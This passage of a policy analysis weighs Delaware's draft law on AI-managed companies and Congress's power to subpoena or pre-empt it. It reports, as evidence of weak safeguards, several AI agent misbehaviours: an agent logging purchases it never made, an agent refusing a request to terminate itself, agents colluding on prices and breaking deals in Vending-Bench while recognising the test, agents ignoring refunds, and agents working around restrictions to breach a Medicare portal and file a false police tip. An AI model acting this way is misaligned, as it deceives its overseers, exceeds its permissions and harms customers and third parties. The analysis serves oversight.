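In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Stan reported that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

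The draft bill would require an AI agent to keep signed records, but it does not require the owner or the state to read them regularly. Luna already had a record of the policy, yet Andon Labs took months to notice that Luna had stopped following it.

Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna's mistakes are less of a risk to them than they would be if an AIC with little money employed them.

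#### The café and the conference

Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm. Its agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. These mistakes were cheap and easy for the staff to spot. Petersson told *Fortune* that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities.

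A more worrying failure came when about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, an agent that had to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo, overloaded with requests, recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time.

Vendo's false entries expose a weakness in Delaware's plan. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that legal form would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable", but a signed record is useful only if it is true. An auditor who read Vendo's notes would have concluded that the supplies were on their way, and could have found the error only by comparing the notes with bank statements or suppliers' receipts.

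Vendo also refused a journalist's request to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That may have been the right response to someone without authority over it, and Andon Labs may still have been able to shut it down. But an AIC's owner would have to swear that it can terminate its agent, and it should be able to do so without the agent's cooperation.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs began a simpler experiment, Project Vend, in 2025. In its first phase, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old.

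Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. When an employee questioned its discounts, it announced a plan to end them but resumed them within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

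On the night of March 31, Claudius began to describe itself as a person. It claimed to have signed a contract at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders. Employees challenged these claims almost immediately, and Claudius returned to normal after inventing an explanation involving April Fools' Day. Anthropic never established what triggered the episode.

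#### Better sales, with people still stepping in

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. One of the most useful changes was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Revenue was still small, at $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000, according to one internal message.

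The experimenters also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes some of this to the two agents running on the same model and so sharing many blind spots. If an AIC's owner used software to supervise its agent, a supervisor built on a different model might catch more errors.

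Employees prevented the agents' worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, but another employee stopped it.

In both cases someone objected before the deal was final, but only because curious colleagues were reading the messages. Under Delaware's draft, an AI agent could sign a contract without asking anyone. Officials could suspend the company for unlawful activity, but they would first have to learn about it. Claudius had to check with a human before making any purchase, and the Sandbox Committee could require a similar check for an AIC's large orders.

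Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The shop lost hundreds of dollars. If this happened to an AIC, its owner might have to add money to pay suppliers, but the stock would probably be gone before the state could intervene.

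By June 2026, Petersson was saying that he did not think humans could run the vending business much better. Lichtenberg reported that he also said agents perform best in simple operations and struggle when they receive a hundred requests at once. Petersson has a business reason to praise agents, but Anthropic's results also show a real improvement after the first phase.

### The Vending-Bench simulation

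Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, which lets it compare models under the same conditions. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays daily fees. It also has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

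The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. That is about 18% of the human estimate. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better, but their scores do not appear to be public.

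#### Price-fixing and broken deals

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents know their rivals are AIs but not which models they are. Three models competed in a round on July 24. The count of broken truces covers all the runs Andon Labs analyzed.

| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
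|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | About $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | About $3,200 | 1 |

AI agents in a simulated vending competition began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. One agent, Sol, proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

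Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so refusing refunds was not necessary for success.

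Newer models have not always behaved better than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models but made less money. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to a summary by the site NeuronFeed. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then pursued it as "market stabilization".

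These results suggest a different threat to competition from the one Comer raised, since AI-run companies could agree among themselves to overcharge customers.

Federal antitrust law would still apply to an AIC, and a state auditor could ask for the emails in which agents discussed a price floor. But someone would have to suspect a cartel first, and a repair shop overcharged slightly for brake pads probably would not. A search for "price-fixing" might also miss a plan labeled "market stabilization". The draft would therefore be more likely to help prove a cartel than to stop one early.

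The Delaware proposal's safeguards would work better for unpaid refunds, because an AIC would have to tell business customers how to complain to the state, and several similar complaints could lead officials to investigate within weeks.

#### What a simulation leaves out

Nobody loses real money in Vending-Bench, and an agent that ignores a refund request does not face a lawsuit or a disputed card payment. Misconduct may therefore be more profitable there than in a real market. An agent may also behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Fable 5 apparently realized this, since it described price-fixing as wrong "even in a simulation".

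The simulation also leaves out serious harm to others, since a vending machine that starts with $500 of imaginary money cannot injure a driver or bankrupt a supplier. Andon Market involves real suppliers and employees, but Andon Labs signed the lease and guarantees the wages. None of these trials has tested the situation in which Delaware's liability shield would matter most, when a company owes strangers more than it has and its owner does not want to pay.

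The simulation ends on a fixed date, so an agent scored on its final balance has little reason to keep customers happy in the last weeks. An AIC's test in Delaware would also have an end date, and an owner who told the agent to maximize cash by then could create the same incentive.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Two recent cases outside these trials involved real organizations that had not agreed to deal with an AI agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

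If an AIC's agent had done this, the owner would have had to notify the Sandbox Administrator "promptly" of an adverse event. The draft lets the Sandbox Committee define such events and sets no deadline in days. The duty could have saved up to three months if the owner had known about the breach in June, but it would have made no difference if the owner had not noticed. The Administrator could suspend a company at once, but only after learning that something was wrong.

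On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

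In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the case took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times.

The draft's notice requirement would not have helped the police, because an AIC would have to notify only the businesses it deals with. Even if the owner had promptly reported the false tip to Delaware officials, the draft does not clearly authorize them to pass a company's report to police in another state. The owner could have warned the police directly, but the draft would not require that.

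Given Claude's habit of working around restrictions, an agent might also ignore or get around an owner's written instructions, such as a $50,000 spending ceiling in an AIC's operating agreement. A bank account that rejects any payment above $50,000 would be safer, provided the agent could not change the setting or split one order into several payments. The draft does not require such controls, although the committee could make them a condition of approval.

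## What Congress can demand of a state and what it could change

Meyer can lawfully ignore Comer's letter because it is only a request. The House Oversight Committee could subpoena the documents, but Comer would have to issue the subpoena before January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Congress could also pass a law restricting AICs, whatever the inquiry finds.

### From a request to a subpoena

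Committees usually begin with a letter. Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, testified to the House that when "mere requests" fail, a committee can use a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents.

House rules let committees issue subpoenas and delegate that power to their chairs. The Oversight Committee has delegated it, so Comer could subpoena Meyer without a vote. The committee's Democrats could not stop him, and they cannot issue their own subpoenas until January.

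#### Legislative purpose

A congressional subpoena is valid only if it serves a legislative purpose, meaning the information it seeks could help Congress make or review laws. The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating the Justice Department and wanted testimony from the former attorney general's brother, an Ohio banker. The Court held that Congress could compel a private citizen to testify because it cannot legislate well without information.

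*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to question witnesses. A labor organizer had refused to tell a House committee which of his acquaintances had once been communists. The Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. It added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure.

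In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court required closer scrutiny of congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers because Congress and the president are rival branches of the same government. That test does not cover governors, though Meyer's lawyers could argue that courts should apply similar scrutiny to subpoenas directed at a state.

TechSpot reported Comer's warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation. That possibility helps him justify the inquiry, and he would not need to have a bill ready. But he could not easily justify it as ordinary oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* quotes an older law that directed committees to monitor how "administrative agencies" carry out federal laws. Delaware is not a federal agency, and its plan does not appear to use federal money or carry out a federal law.

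A subpoena for safety assessments would be easier to defend than one for emails about how to win votes in Delaware's legislature, because the assessments could help Congress decide whether AI-run companies need a federal rule. The emails would mostly show how one state conducts its politics.

#### Contempt

If Meyer defied a subpoena, the House could hold him in contempt. According to Garvey (2017), in *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, contempt can serve to force someone to comply, to punish them or to remove an obstruction. The House has three ways to enforce it:

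- **Prosecution.** Defying a valid subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in jail. The full House votes to refer the case, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.
- **A lawsuit.** The House can ask a federal court to order compliance. This can be slow: a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021.
- **Arrest by Congress.** Either chamber can detain a person itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

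The threat of contempt is sometimes enough to make a witness testify. In January 2026, Comer's committee considered contempt resolutions against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had refused to appear for depositions. Comer told members that subpoenas "are not mere suggestions", according to the committee's *Clintons Must Be Held Accountable for Refusing to Comply*. Before the full House voted, the Clintons agreed to testify.

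### Whether Congress can compel a governor

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a congressional committee can force a sitting governor to produce state records, and lower courts have had few chances to consider the question. In 1960, the director of the Port of New York Authority, run jointly by New York and New Jersey, withheld documents from a House committee on the two governors' instructions. A court convicted him of contempt, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in *Tobin v. United States* (1962). The appeals court found that the House had not clearly authorized such a broad inquiry, so it did not have to rule on the states' rights.

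Meyer's best argument would be the rule against commandeering, which bars Congress from making state officials carry out federal policy. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. Searching the governor's files for a House committee is also work for the federal government.

The committee could reply that it is only seeking information, and that private citizens and companies must obey subpoenas too. In *Printz*, the Court left open whether Congress may require states to supply information. The committee probably has the better argument on existing records that bear on a possible federal law, but Meyer's case would be strong enough to keep the dispute in court for months.

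But Meyer might have to wait for the House to act first. An analysis posted by the House Science Committee Democrats describes how the Constitution's protection for legislative work blocked a lawsuit against members of Congress over a subpoena in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). Meyer could still defend himself if the Justice Department prosecuted him or the House sued. In a lawsuit, he could also claim Delaware's immunity. States are not immune from suits by the United States, but it is unclear whether one chamber of Congress, suing alone, counts as the United States.

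#### Two demands on Minnesota's governor

House committees have recently made several demands of governors, but none appears to have settled the constitutional question. Minnesota's Tim Walz received both a subpoena and an invitation to testify.

In September 2024, Foxx (2024), who then chaired the House Education and the Workforce Committee, subpoenaed Walz for documents about Feeding Our Future, a nonprofit at the center of a fraud involving federal money for children's meals. She gave him two weeks to respond. Seventeen months later, the committee complained that his response was still incomplete and left out text messages with his staff, according to the Daily Caller's *Tim Walz Accused Of Stonewalling Key Probe* (2026). There appears to have been no contempt vote.

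Comer got a quicker result without compulsion. His committee opened an inquiry into fraud in Minnesota's social services in December 2025, and on December 31 it invited Walz to testify (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Walz appeared on March 4, 2026, and defended the state's efforts against fraud (Bauer, 2026, *Gov. Walz testifies that Trump's immigration crackdown hampered Minnesota's fraud fight*). The same day, the committee published an interim staff report based partly on interviews with nine current and former state employees (House Oversight Committee, 2026, *Oversight Committee Releases Explosive Testimony Revealing Minnesota Fraud Cover-Up*).

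The Minnesota inquiries concerned federal money, so Congress had a clearer interest in them than in Delaware's draft bill. Congress also had a clear interest in California's vehicle standards, which it had nullified in 2025. After several requests failed, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee subpoenaed the head of the state's air quality agency for documents about those standards, including the agency's communications with the governor's office, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Issues Subpoena to California Air Resources Board*.

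Comer could also seek the Delaware documents from Norm Ai, which should have its own copies of its emails and agreements with the state. As a private company, it could not claim a state's constitutional protections, and a committee does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold documents. Comer would probably learn about industry involvement faster by subpoenaing Norm Ai than by fighting the governor. A subpoena to the company would be less useful for obtaining the state's own safety assessments, if any exist.

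### After January 3

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Robert Garcia of California, the committee's senior Democrat, is to replace Comer as chair.

Garcia has promised to investigate the Trump family, "corporate corruption", immigration enforcement and the handling of the Epstein files, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026). The statement does not mention Delaware. An inquiry into a company's influence on a state bill could fall under corporate corruption, but Garcia would have to be willing to pursue a fellow Democrat.

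A House committee's subpoenas generally lapse when a Congress ends, and the new committee has to decide whether to reissue them. As of December 5, Comer had about four weeks left. If he subpoenaed Meyer in mid-December and Meyer refused to comply, the committee and then the full House would have about two weeks, over the holidays, to vote on contempt. The incoming Democratic House could drop any lawsuit filed in that time, so Meyer has little to fear from waiting.

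Republicans on the committee could continue the inquiry by writing letters and publishing what they receive, but they could not compel anyone to answer. The Foxx subpoena had a better chance of surviving because her party kept the House, and the next Republican chair continued to press Walz.

### What Congress could enact

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Company law has stayed mostly with the states because Congress has chosen to leave it there, with some exceptions. Delaware lets a corporation lend money to its officers, but since 2002 a federal law has barred most such loans at publicly traded companies. Congress also passed the 2021 law on reporting companies' real owners, which a federal appeals court upheld in December 2025.

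Congress cannot tell a state which laws to pass. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The justices reasoned that forbidding a state legislature to pass a law intrudes on it as much as ordering it to pass one. Congress could ban sports betting directly, but it could not make New Jersey keep its own ban.

The wording of a federal law on AI-run companies would therefore matter:

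| Federal rule | Whom it governs | Probably valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware must repeal its AIC law | The state legislature | No |
| No state may authorize a company that an AI agent manages | State legislatures | No |
| No company may trade across state lines unless a human manages it | Companies | Yes |
| A company's owner must pay for injuries that its AI agent causes | Owners | Yes |

The third rule would leave Delaware's statute in place but make it nearly useless. Harbor Parts, the hypothetical truck-parts wholesaler, could still exist, but it could not sell brake pads to a shop in Ohio. The fourth rule would let the company keep trading but would remove the protection that Comer objects to. If the owner, Harbor Holdings, had the money, the drivers in the brake example could collect their $5 million from it without arguing about how much capital Harbor Parts held.

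#### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also offer states money with conditions attached. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In 2012, the Court found it coercive for Congress to threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding if the state refused to expand the program.

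A small grant could outweigh the little Delaware would earn from the sandbox, but it would be much less persuasive if AICs became a routine choice for new businesses. The grant would also need some connection to AI or business regulation.

### The federal AI bills

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Most of the prominent ones concern companies that develop powerful models, and none of the proposals below appears to mention companies managed by an AI agent.

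In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably not affect Delaware's bill, which concerns the use of AI to run a business. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The Senate draft's effect on Delaware would depend on whether a statute about companies counts as an AI law.

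By December the main proposals had moved away from overriding the states. The newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4.

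| Proposal | Main requirement | Probable effect on an AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the regulator blocks the model its agent uses |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Its agent might have to wait for a new model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers | People it harms might be able to sue the agent's developer |

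A federal law with an exception for stronger state laws might still override Delaware's liability shield. The exception would let states be stricter than the federal minimum, but the shield reduces what an injured person can recover. If Congress made owners liable for what their AI agents do, Delaware could not use the exception to excuse them.

#### Liability to third parties

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not change the liability shield for an AIC's owner. In the brake example, the Act might let the drivers sue the agent's developer for the $4.75 million that Harbor Parts could not pay.

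They would first have to show that the rule covered their case. An agent that broke into a stranger's computer system would be a clear example of an unintended action against a third party. The agent at Harbor Parts bought and sold brake parts, as its owner wanted, but did so carelessly. The developer could argue that this was a bad business decision and that Harbor Parts should pay for it.

According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would also help third parties sue AI developers. Either bill could reduce the losses that an AIC leaves third parties to bear. They would do less to make the owner careful, since the developer would pay.

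Federal law may also take effect too late for the first AICs. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If the liability rule were among them and Congress passed the act in July 2027, the rule would start in January 2029, when Delaware's sandbox could already have been open for a year.

A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. If every House member voted, 258 Democrats would need 32 Republicans to join them for an override. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers of both parties more willing to regulate AI but did not expect quick results.

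### Republicans and state AI laws

Comer's inquiry is in tension with his party's recent efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Two House Republicans, Obernolte and Brian Babin, asked Congress's audit agency in February to review state and federal AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026).

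Their main complaint is that 50 sets of rules are hard for companies to follow. Some Democrats agree, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis. He signed his state's AI law but warned of a "state-by-state patchwork" and called for a national policy to replace it, according to a letter to the Commerce Department criticizing the law, posted by the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans.

Unlike the laws that Republicans usually attack, Delaware's plan would waive rules and create a new option for companies, so a moratorium on state restrictions would not stop it. To stop the plan, Congress would have to impose its own restriction or liability, which is the kind of AI regulation many Republicans have resisted.

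Comer does not appear to have addressed this tension directly, but his stated concerns offer a way to reconcile the two positions. If little-known interests can use a state AI initiative against their competitors, that is a reason to distrust state rules of either kind. One state's lenient company law could also affect people in the other 49. Comer took a similar approach in the House Oversight Committee's inquiry into AI pricing, where the committee supported companies' use of AI to set prices but objected to secrecy that could harm consumers.

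Patibanda-Sanchez presents the AIC as a way to supervise AI-run businesses, and does not accept that Delaware is simply loosening the rules. On that view, a federal ban would remove the safeguards and leave the same software running ordinary LLCs.

Democrats in Congress may face a similar conflict. Many have defended the states' freedom to pass stronger AI laws while Congress delays, but the AIC's liability shield could leave injured people with less compensation. They could support Delaware's right to experiment and still vote for a federal liability rule that overrides part of it.
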